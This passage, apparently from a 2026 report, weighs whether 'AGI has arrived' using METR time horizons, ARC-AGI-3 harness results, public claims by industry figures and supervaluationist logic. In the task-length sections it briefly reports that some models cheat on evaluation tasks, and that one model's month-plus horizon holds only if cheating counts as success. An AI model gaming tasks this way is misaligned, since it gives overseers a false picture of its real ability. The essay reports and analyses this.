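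OpenAI's October figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos months earlier. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for work at Google. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's estimate extrapolates from benchmarks, whereas the company figures come from real work. The comparison with METR's figure isn't exact, because a company's researchers know their projects and METR's contractors don't. But this could explain a tenfold gap at most, and Naam finds gaps of 33 and 41 times.

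METR has begun to test less tidy work. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, one of which draws on a collection of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

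METR found similar trends in other fields, so growth in software horizons may still be a reasonable guide to how fast AI is improving elsewhere, though not to the level it has reached in those fields.

### The verdict in late 2026

"AGI has arrived" is false if AGI means a 1-year or 1-month AGI. Agents at OpenAI fail most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and nothing suggests they do better on most month-long work. The only figure that puts GPT-5.6 Sol above a month counts cheating as success and covers only software.

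A 1-day AGI has probably not arrived either. METR's 50% horizons for the best models exceed eight hours, but software is only part of cognitive work, and Epoch would have sent back Astra's work on tasks well outside programming. Someone who thinks a day is enough for AGI would have to show that models also beat most experts at tasks like negotiating deals and reviewing papers.

If t is an hour, "AGI has arrived" is probably true when "most" means a bare majority of tasks and "beats" means producing a better result on a typical attempt. It is doubtful when the system must beat experts reliably, because the 80% horizon on real research work is minutes. If t can be anything from an hour to a year, the sentence is therefore probably true on some readings of the definition and false on others, and it is clearly false if t must be at least a month.

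## Definitions by learning new tasks

Most of the definitions so far depend on what a system can already do. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, thinks this measures the wrong thing. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may show only how much practice it has had. Someone who has memorised a Finnish phrase book can order dinner in Helsinki, but it doesn't follow that they learn languages quickly.

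### Chollet's definition and his practical criterion

Chollet, quoted by ARC Prize, defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had practised. If two systems become equally good at a game, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent. On this view, AGI is a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

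"Any" is stricter than the "most" in other definitions, but the wording is still a partial sharpening because it doesn't settle whether physical skills count or which resource the system must use efficiently. For example, a system might need fewer attempts than a person but far more money.

Chollet offered a more practical criterion in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). AGI will be here, he wrote, when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes "simply impossible". OpenAI's o3 model had just scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, in which a system must use a few examples to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

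The criterion is easier to meet than the definition. A system that could do everything people find easy might still take longer than a person to learn surgery. But a system that learned every skill as efficiently as people do would also be able to do everything they find easy, given the chance to learn. So if people can still devise tasks that they find easy but AI can't do, AI has met neither the criterion nor the definition.

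### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's attempt to measure this kind of learning. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes it as a set of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

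A player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and carry out a plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. If people need *h* actions and the system needs *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above human performance. A system that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The table shows an invented system playing a five-level game.

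| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | did not finish | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 4.75 out of 15, or about 32%, although the system completed four of the five levels. A low score can therefore result from slow learning as well as from failure.

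To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and took roughly the median number of actions among those who completed each level. An earlier version used the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it, and for many games six or more did. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, and a randomly chosen adult would probably score well below 100%.

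### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, on his blog The Algorithmic Bridge, gives the scores for the next few models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the jump in scores in July. Astra had doubled the July record less than six months after the benchmark's release.

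| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September), Standard harness | 62.7% |

Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards a model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and condenses long conversations.

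Suppose someone is solving a maze and, after every step, forgets everything except what they have jotted on a card. They might still get out, but they would waste steps working out the same things again. Astra seems to have had much the same trouble. These are some of ARC Prize's results for different settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
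|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in that harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. When both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter runs also used about half as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

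The same two settings had raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company wrote that it had been puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, not with the 99.9% that many reports used after Astra's launch.

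Systems in the public ARC Prize competition are much further behind. They must run without a network connection, so they cannot call a model such as Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) lists an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games.

### Which system passed?

Astra matches human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter but not without it. These results don't conflict, because the model with the adapter and the model without it are different systems. The claim "Astra passed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that Astra used the adapter.

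Harnesses are not all equally good. ARC Prize built one that contained as much human know-how about the public games as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3%. The people who wrote the harness deserve most of the credit for that score. Researchers at Duke University built another harness after studying three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

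The Provider Adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them. The human players did not have to forget their reasoning after each move either. The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies' models alike, and that ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Equal treatment is a good reason to use it for comparing models, but a weak reason to deny that the better-equipped system learns well. Needing to remember their own thoughts in order to learn would not make a person less intelligent.

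### Why a perfect score is not enough

ARC Prize writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and when it launched the benchmark it warned that a top score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games, unlike most of life, are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals.

Chollet's criterion supports this caution because it covers all the tasks that people could devise. One task that is easy for people and hard for AI is enough to show that the criterion hasn't been met, whereas solving a benchmark only shows that AI can do the tasks in it. ARC Prize designs each version of its ARC test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. When o3 came close to mastering the first version, the foundation had a second ready within months, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later. Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. Someone who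 had declared AGI because AI did well on either version would have been wrong by Chollet's criterion, because the next version showed that there were still tasks that people found easy and AI found hard.

The next ARC test may not settle the matter in the same way. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to an "ARC-AGI-4" on open-ended innovation. But regular humans don't find it easy to invent things or improve AI systems. If Astra failed such a test, it would fall short of the best human minds, but that would not be a counterexample to the criterion. If test designers turned to harder subjects because they had run out of easy ones, that would be some evidence that AGI had arrived.

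Astra's score also falls short of the definition. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the score counts only actions, not time spent thinking, a choice the designers call "opinionated". The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, roughly twenty times what ARC Prize paid its human players. So whether Astra learns these games more efficiently than people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money.

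The games are also quick to learn, and people who finished one typically took about eight minutes. "Any skill a human can" acquire includes accountancy, a second language and a new job, which take months or years to learn. A system could be excellent at learning for eight minutes but unable to keep building on what it learned for a year.

### Does the benchmark measure one kind of puzzle?

Sceptics can object that Astra is good at grid games rather than at learning. A narrowly trained model had already scored well on an earlier test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, close to o3's score on a different set, although nobody would call it generally intelligent. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

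Large models may also have been trained on similar tasks. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's number code for colours (3 for green, for example) while solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. It concluded that the model's training had probably included a lot of ARC material.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this. They kept most games private, made those games unlike the public ones, and checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest that the games were too similar. These precautions make it unlikely that Astra remembered the answers. But they can't rule out practice on thousands of home-made games in the same format, which was public before Opus 5 and Astra came out.

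There is some evidence of such narrow gains for Opus 5. The researcher Guanghan Ning runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, and The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but can't show that it was.

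Astra's other results were also less dramatic. It scored 61 on the broad index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at the launch, the same as the model it replaced. The firm introduced harder tasks the next day, so the old index may not have been sensitive enough to detect an improvement, but an eightfold gain in general learning ability should have appeared somewhere in it.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* raises another doubt by arguing that results on the games depend on perception, not planning. If so, some models may have failed because they couldn't make out the picture in a grid of numbers, and part of the rise since March could come from better perception. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play some games almost perfectly once the Duke harness gave it a strategy.

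The objection doesn't show that Astra's learning is fake. ARC Prize's recordings show it working out unfamiliar rules and inventing a compact notation to keep track of them, which is what the test was meant to detect. But the objection does mean we can't generalize from these games to everything else. Chollet's definition already accounts for this limit, since it measures how efficiently a system learns over a scope of tasks, and the scope here is small, orderly games.

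### The verdict in late 2026

By Chollet's criterion, "AGI has arrived" is clearly false if physical tasks count, since there are many tasks people find easy that robots can do only in limited settings. If only mental tasks count, it is probably false, but the evidence is weaker than it was in the spring. The clearest failures were in other models. GPT-5 could not remember a grocery list, and Opus 5 had trouble with unfamiliar combinations of rules. Astra may have overcome both weaknesses. But the criterion requires that it be "simply impossible" to design tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and no one could be confident of that until designers had tried hard to find such tasks for Astra and kept failing.

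Chollet's definition is harder to meet, so we can give the same answer with more confidence. "AGI has arrived" is true only if AGI means matching people's action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 and the Provider Adapter counts as part of the system. ARC Prize, which built the test, rejects that definition.

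## Whether "AGI has arrived" is true, false or neither in late 2026

### The September claims and the replies

Brockman ended OpenAI's press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. In the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman is using AGI as a marketing term. But Brockman also said plainly, "For me personally, I do think we're there", in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, as quoted in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

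Huang's post came three days after the launch. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked how soon AI could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). His listeners in March at least knew which test he had in mind, but his September post named no test, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

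Marcus answered within hours. Forrester quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and that otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They describe the tasks as ranging from ordinary to exceptional:

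- Ordinary adults might manage four of them: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning the basics of a new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the limits of the most proficient humans: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

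A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score only six, so it would still need two of the hardest four. Even if one of those was formalising proofs, the other would require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Hardly any human would pass. Marcus and Brundage reasonably present success as "strong evidence" of generality, but failure is not strong evidence against it. Roytburg treats the list as a way of making "a well-educated adult" tangible, although only four of the tasks fit that description. The economist Basil Halperin told her that "by that standard" we "just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He may well be right that AI has not met the standard, but most well-educated adults would not meet it either.

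The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison on 10 September. The society notes that Brockman gave no definition either and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its design does not explain.

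The AGI Society also discusses a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had just disclosed the solution and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof, which is a good reason not to count it in Astra's favour. But "AGI has arrived" doesn't name a model. If "arrived" means "built", an unreleased system could make the sentence true even if "Astra is AGI" were false.

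### The five verdicts together

The table collects the verdicts of the five families of definitions. "Probably" marks a judgement that further evidence could overturn.

| Family | "AGI has arrived" is true if AGI means | It is false if AGI means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | outperforming the median adult on a majority of desk tasks, with a person checking the results (probably) | outperforming excellent professionals in every desk occupation | divided |
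| Breadth and level | meeting the expert tier of Chen and colleagues | scoring 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues | divided |
| Passing for human | passing a short conversation test with a persona | officially passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test | divided |
| Length of task | beating experts at a bare majority of one-hour tasks on a typical attempt (probably) | beating experts at most tasks that take a month or a year | divided |
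| Learning new tasks | nothing that Chollet proposes | learning any skill as efficiently as people do | no |

If all these definitions are admissible, "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false. The doubtful entries don't affect this result, because it takes only one definition that makes the sentence clearly true and one that makes it clearly false. Models have passed short conversation tests, which makes the sentence true if that is all AGI requires, but no model comes close to doing a year's work in most fields, as a stricter definition demands.

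The result doesn't depend on any one family either. If we drop the economic definitions, the definitions by breadth, by conversation and by length of task still disagree, so the sentence stays in the gap. The same happens if we drop any other family. There are 31 ways to keep at least one of the five families (2⁵ − 1), and 30 of them include a family with a divided verdict. The sentence becomes superfalse only if we keep the definitions by learning alone, and no choice of families makes it supertrue.

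Dropping whole families is a crude test, however, because several of the "true" entries depend on the same lenient reading of "most". If "most" had to mean 95% wherever it occurs, the desk-task reading of the Charter, the one-hour reading of t-AGI and the Competent level of Morris and colleagues would probably all give "no". "AGI has arrived" would then be neither supertrue nor superfalse only because of the short conversation tests and the expert tier. If those two were also inadmissible, the sentence would be superfalse. Someone who claims that it is supertrue has more to prove than a sceptic, because they would have to exclude at least one definition in every family, including everything Chollet has proposed.

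Adding definitions to the set of admissible precisifications can remove supertruths and superfalsehoods, but it can't create any or turn a supertruth into a superfalsehood. Let K be a set of admissible precisifications, and let K⁺ contain everything in K and more. A sentence that is true on every member of K⁺ is also true on every member of K, so every sentence that is supertrue on K⁺ was already supertrue on K. The same argument works for superfalsehood. A sentence that is supertrue on K can't be superfalse on K⁺, because K⁺ still contains the precisifications on which it was true.

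The proof applies only to sentences that do not contain "definitely", because the truth of "definitely P" on one precisification depends on whether P is true on the others. For example, adding a strict definition can change "It is not definitely the case that AGI has arrived" from false to true.

So nobody can establish that AGI has arrived by proposing a new definition that Astra meets. Forrester applied its own 2025 criteria and concluded that AGI was here but "barely competent". Even if its definition is admissible, adding it does not remove the definitions that Astra fails. Reviving Fridman's billion-dollar-company definition would not help Huang's defenders for the same reason. They need to show that the definitions Astra fails are not admissible. Similarly, sceptics could not make "AGI has arrived" false by adding the Marcus–Brundage list, because Astra would still meet the lenient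 definitions.

### How long the gap lasts

We have held the date fixed so far, but machines will meet different definitions at different times. Suppose they meet each definition d on a date t(d) and continue to meet it afterwards. On that definition, "AGI has arrived" is false before t(d) and true from then on. The sentence is therefore superfalse (false on every definition) before the earliest of these dates and supertrue (true on every definition) from the latest date on. In between, it is true on some definitions and false on others.

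In this example, machines meet the toy definition based on tests on 1 March 2025, the one based on jobs on 1 June 2028 and the one based on games on 1 October 2031. The dates are invented.

| "AGI has arrived", said on | Tests | Jobs | Games | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | false | false | false | superfalse |
| 1 January 2027 | true | false | false | gap |
| 1 January 2030 | true | true | false | gap |
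| 1 January 2032 | true | true | true | supertrue |

The gap lasts six years and seven months. The status of the sentence does not change when machines meet the jobs definition in 2028, though that might be the most important of the three events for most people.

If machines never meet one of the definitions, the gap never closes. A definition that has been met can also stop being met. Under a definition that ties its cost limit to human wages, a system that qualifies today would stop qualifying if wages fell far enough. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids a similar problem with skill by comparing machines with the professionals of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs.

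Some sentences about AGI are true even though its arrival date is indefinite. In 2032, "There was a first day on which AGI existed" is supertrue, because each definition gives such a day, though not the same one. "1 March 2025 was the first day" is true on the tests definition and false on the other two, so it is neither supertrue nor superfalse. The same goes for the matching sentences about 1 June 2028 and 1 October 2031. For any other date, the sentence is superfalse. A historian writing in 2032 could truthfully say that AGI first existed some time between March 2025 and October 2031, but could not truthfully give the date, and no archival evidence could settle it. In 2027, even "There was a first day" would be neither supertrue nor superfalse, since on two of the definitions that day had not yet come.

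Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that the dates can be far apart because AI's abilities have turned out to be "jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others. She says people used to have some reason to ignore the differences between definitions. If machines had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

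Uneven progress across skills can make machines meet rival definitions of AGI years apart, as a simple model shows. Suppose that machines have three skills, all at 0 at the start of 2020, and that the human level is 50. One definition requires the human level in at least one skill, the second requires it on average, and the third requires it in every skill. If each skill improves by 10 points a year, machines meet all three definitions at the start of 2025. Now suppose that one skill improves by 20 points a year and the other two by 5. The average still rises by 10 points a year, but machines meet the first definition in mid-2022, the second at the start of 2025 and the third at the start of 2030, a gap of seven and a half years between the first and the last.

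Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Speakers could once use the term and be understood because no existing system met any of the definitions. She thinks that today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. In supervaluationist terms, "AGI has arrived" used to be superfalse, meaning false on every definition, and is now neither supertrue nor superfalse.

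Speakers still disagree about when that change happened. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, by some older definitions, we reached AGI several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because a machine that has learned to predict text can do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks today's machines are still not general, since a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. The gap may also last a long time. It would last about 25 years if it opened with GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that passed a short conversation test, and closes in 2050, the expert panel's median date for machines to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The panel may be too pessimistic, and its date assumes that machines will meet the definition at all, but even half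 that time would be long enough for many more announcements.

### If GPT-5.6 Sol counts, does Astra?

Even when "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false, one can often compare systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model than Astra, so "If Sol is AGI, so is Astra" sounds obviously true. It would be false only on a definition that Sol meets and Astra does not.

| Family | Evidence | Could Sol qualify and Astra not? |
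|---|---|---|
| Economic value | No model did better than Astra at Epoch's tasks | unlikely |
| Breadth and level | Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for neither model | unlikely |
| Passing for human | The published conversation experiments used other models | possibly |
| Length of task | Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating as failure, but over 270 hours with cheating as success | possibly, if cheating counts as success |
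| Learning new tasks | In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra 62.7% | no |

The two exceptions arise because a better model won't necessarily score higher. If Astra cheats less than Sol, it could have a shorter time horizon under the rule that counts cheating as success. In a conversation test, showing too much knowledge may reveal that a model isn't human, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA. The AGI Society's use of Turing test results from earlier GPT models is therefore risky, because it assumes that Astra can do whatever an older model could, and that assumption is weaker than usual for this test.

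The supertrue connection is more cautious: if one system is AGI, and another is at least as good in every respect that matters to the definition, then the other is AGI too. Testers would have to determine whether Astra is at least as good as Sol in all those respects.

### Musk, LeCun and superintelligence

Penumbral connections also hold between different words. According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, Elon Musk wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed his readers to the singularity. He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is more than 160 years old. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Musk did not say which model he considered superintelligent.

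The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

Toner describes "superintelligence" as AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways. Speakers treat this as a higher standard than AGI, so every admissible precisification of the two words makes superintelligence at least as hard to achieve as AGI. "If superintelligence has arrived, so has AGI" is therefore supertrue. On some precisifications AGI has not arrived, and on those superintelligence has not arrived either, so "Superintelligence has arrived" is not supertrue. If Musk's "undeniably" means "definitely", his claim is false.

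This argument depends on superintelligence being general. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and a machine could be superhuman at proving theorems without being AGI. If Musk meant only superhuman ability in a narrow field, his claim doesn't entail that AGI has arrived, but he was also claiming much less than his words suggested.

LeCun's examples are relevant only if "superintelligence" covers physical skills. If at least one admissible precisification covers them and treats failure at driving as disqualifying, then superintelligence has not definitely arrived. The examples don't show that it has definitely not arrived, because a definition restricted to mental work wouldn't require a machine to drive. Refuting the claim about superintelligence also wouldn't refute the claim about AGI, because superintelligence entails AGI but not the reverse.

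### Denying that AGI has arrived

As long as "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false, "It is not definitely the case that AGI has arrived" is true, but "AGI has not arrived" is not true. Many of the people quoted above used wording that falls between these two sentences.

| Speaker | Claim | Status if the arrival sentence is in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | AGI has arrived | not true |
| Brockman | he personally thinks "we're there" | not true, unless he had an easier definition in mind |
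| Forrester | AGI has arrived on its own definition | may be true |
| Halperin | AGI has not arrived by the standard of the ten tasks | may be true |
| Marcus, replying to Huang | Huang gave no evidence and no definitions | says nothing either way about arrival |
| AGI Society | no test for AGI is generally accepted | says nothing either way about arrival |
| Toner and Musser | systems meet some definitions and not others | true |

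Forrester and Halperin don't contradict each other, because each applies a stated standard, and Astra could meet Forrester's while failing the ten tasks. Halperin would have overstated his case only if he had dropped the words "by that standard".

Marcus's criticism of Huang's assertion is fair whether or not AGI has arrived. He had taken a stronger position earlier in the year. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that people who claim AGI has been achieved confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which the paper treats as historically central to the idea. If the meaning of "AGI" requires such flexibility, the lenient definitions are inadmissible and "AGI has not arrived" could be supertrue. If flexibility is only one acceptable requirement among several, the argument supports only the weaker claim that AGI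 has not definitely arrived.

Brockman's remarks are harder to classify. If AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and Astra is in the grey area, a careful speaker would not assert that "we're there". But "for me personally" may mean he was using "AGI" in his own preferred sense. In that case he could be right, though his listeners would need to know that sense to learn anything from him.

### Can an "or" sentence be true if neither half is?

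The analysis so far treats truth as supertruth, which many philosophers think is a mistake. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, consider a patch of colour on the border between pink and red. Supervaluationists count "The patch is pink or the patch is red" as true. But if a listener asked which it was, the speaker couldn't answer, even with the patch in plain view. Braun and Sider think the sentence doesn't even seem true. They argue that, on the ordinary conception of truth, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is, and a "there is" sentence is true only if it is true of something in particular. On this conception, neither "AGI has arrived or it has not" nor, in the invented history above, "There was a first day on which AGI existed" is true.

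Supervaluationists can reply that people do use "or" in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is borderline tall. One can't sincerely assert that he is tall, or that he is of average height, but one can assert that he is either tall or of average height, which is useful because it rules out his being short. Braun and Sider report different intuitions about such sentences, so the example won't persuade everyone, but it shows that their rule isn't obviously part of ordinary usage.

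The sentence about a first day is more awkward because it seems to imply that AGI has a sharp beginning. The supervaluationist will say that listeners confuse "Definitely, some day was the first", which is true in 2032, with "Some day was definitely the first", which is false. Only the second implies a sharp beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the complaint that supervaluationists who reply this way assert that there is a threshold and then add that there isn't really one. The distinction answers the charge of contradiction, but it leaves "There was a first day" meaning less than most people would take it to mean.

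A related objection is that supervaluationists who equate truth with supertruth must reject, for borderline cases, the seemingly trivial principle that "AGI has arrived" is true if and only if AGI has arrived. Together with "AGI has arrived or it has not", this principle implies that either the arrival sentence or its negation is true, which leaves no room for a gap. On the toy jobs definition, for example, the middle system is AGI, but "This is AGI" is not supertrue. Supervaluationists can keep a weaker rule that lets one infer "'AGI has arrived' is true" from "AGI has arrived" and vice versa, which covers most but not all uses of the word "true".

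### Does a precise definition change the subject?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, argue against using precisifications at all. Suppose that hair covers one-ninth of Al's head, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether a man with that much hair is bald. They argue that this follows from what "bald" means, so it is a conceptual truth, like the truth that nothing is both red and pink all over. Supervaluationists require precisifications to respect such truths, but every precisification of "bald" makes "Al is bald" either true or false. So if the meaning of "bald" leaves Al's case open, no precisification respects that meaning.

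Applied to AGI, the objection is that if the word's meaning leaves Astra's case open, any definition precise enough to decide the case changes the word's meaning. People often stipulate such definitions, but that would not persuade Fodor and Lepore. A school lunch programme can count ketchup as a vegetable without showing that ketchup is one. OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit test likewise seems to count a system as AGI without showing that it is one.

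Fine answers that the meaning of a vague word includes the ways speakers could make it more precise. Counting ketchup as a vegetable is not one of these ways, because it changes a clear case. Fodor and Lepore think this just assumes that a word's borderline cases are not essential to its meaning, which they deny.

A better reply uses the word "definitely". The meaning of "bald" guarantees only that Al is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. This remains true on every precisification, because "definitely" means "on every precisification". On a precisification on which Al is bald, "Al is bald" is true and "Al is definitely bald" is still false, so no conceptual truth is violated. Similarly, a definition on which Astra is AGI doesn't imply that Astra is definitely AGI. Fodor and Lepore could insist that the conceptual truth is stronger and rules out even "Al is bald", but they would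 then need an argument that doesn't already assume that a sentence in the gap can't be true on a precisification.

### Are all vague sentences untrue?

Braun and Sider go further than their objection and hold that a sentence is true or false only if it has a unique meaning. Vague sentences have many equally good candidate meanings, so on this view no vague sentence is true or false, not even "A man with no hairs on his head is bald". Braun and Sider use "approximate truth" for what supervaluationists call supertruth. They think people usually ignore vagueness, and that this does no harm when the candidate meanings are all true or all false.

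On this view, ordinary statements are at best approximately true. "A pocket calculator is not AGI" is approximately true, but "AGI has arrived" isn't. Huang's mistake would be to ignore the vagueness of "AGI" where it matters. The view also explains why so many people responded by asking what he meant. Braun and Sider point out that someone asked exactly when a few stones become a heap will say it depends on what you mean by "heap", which they regard as the right answer.

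Supervaluationists object that if Braun and Sider are right, almost nothing anyone has ever said is true. Braun and Sider accept that this includes every sentence in their own paper. They can call those sentences approximately true, but "approximately true" is also vague, so that claim isn't true either. Equating truth with supertruth avoids this problem and lets us say truthfully that snow is white and that a calculator isn't AGI. For "AGI has arrived", though, the choice makes little difference, because both sides sort the definitions in the same way and agree that someone who asserts the sentence without a definition makes a mistake.

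### Why isn't truth on one definition enough?

Subvaluationism would change more, because it counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one precisification, and as false if it is false on at least one. "AGI has arrived" and "AGI has not arrived" would then each be both true and false, so Huang and anyone who contradicted him would both have said something true.

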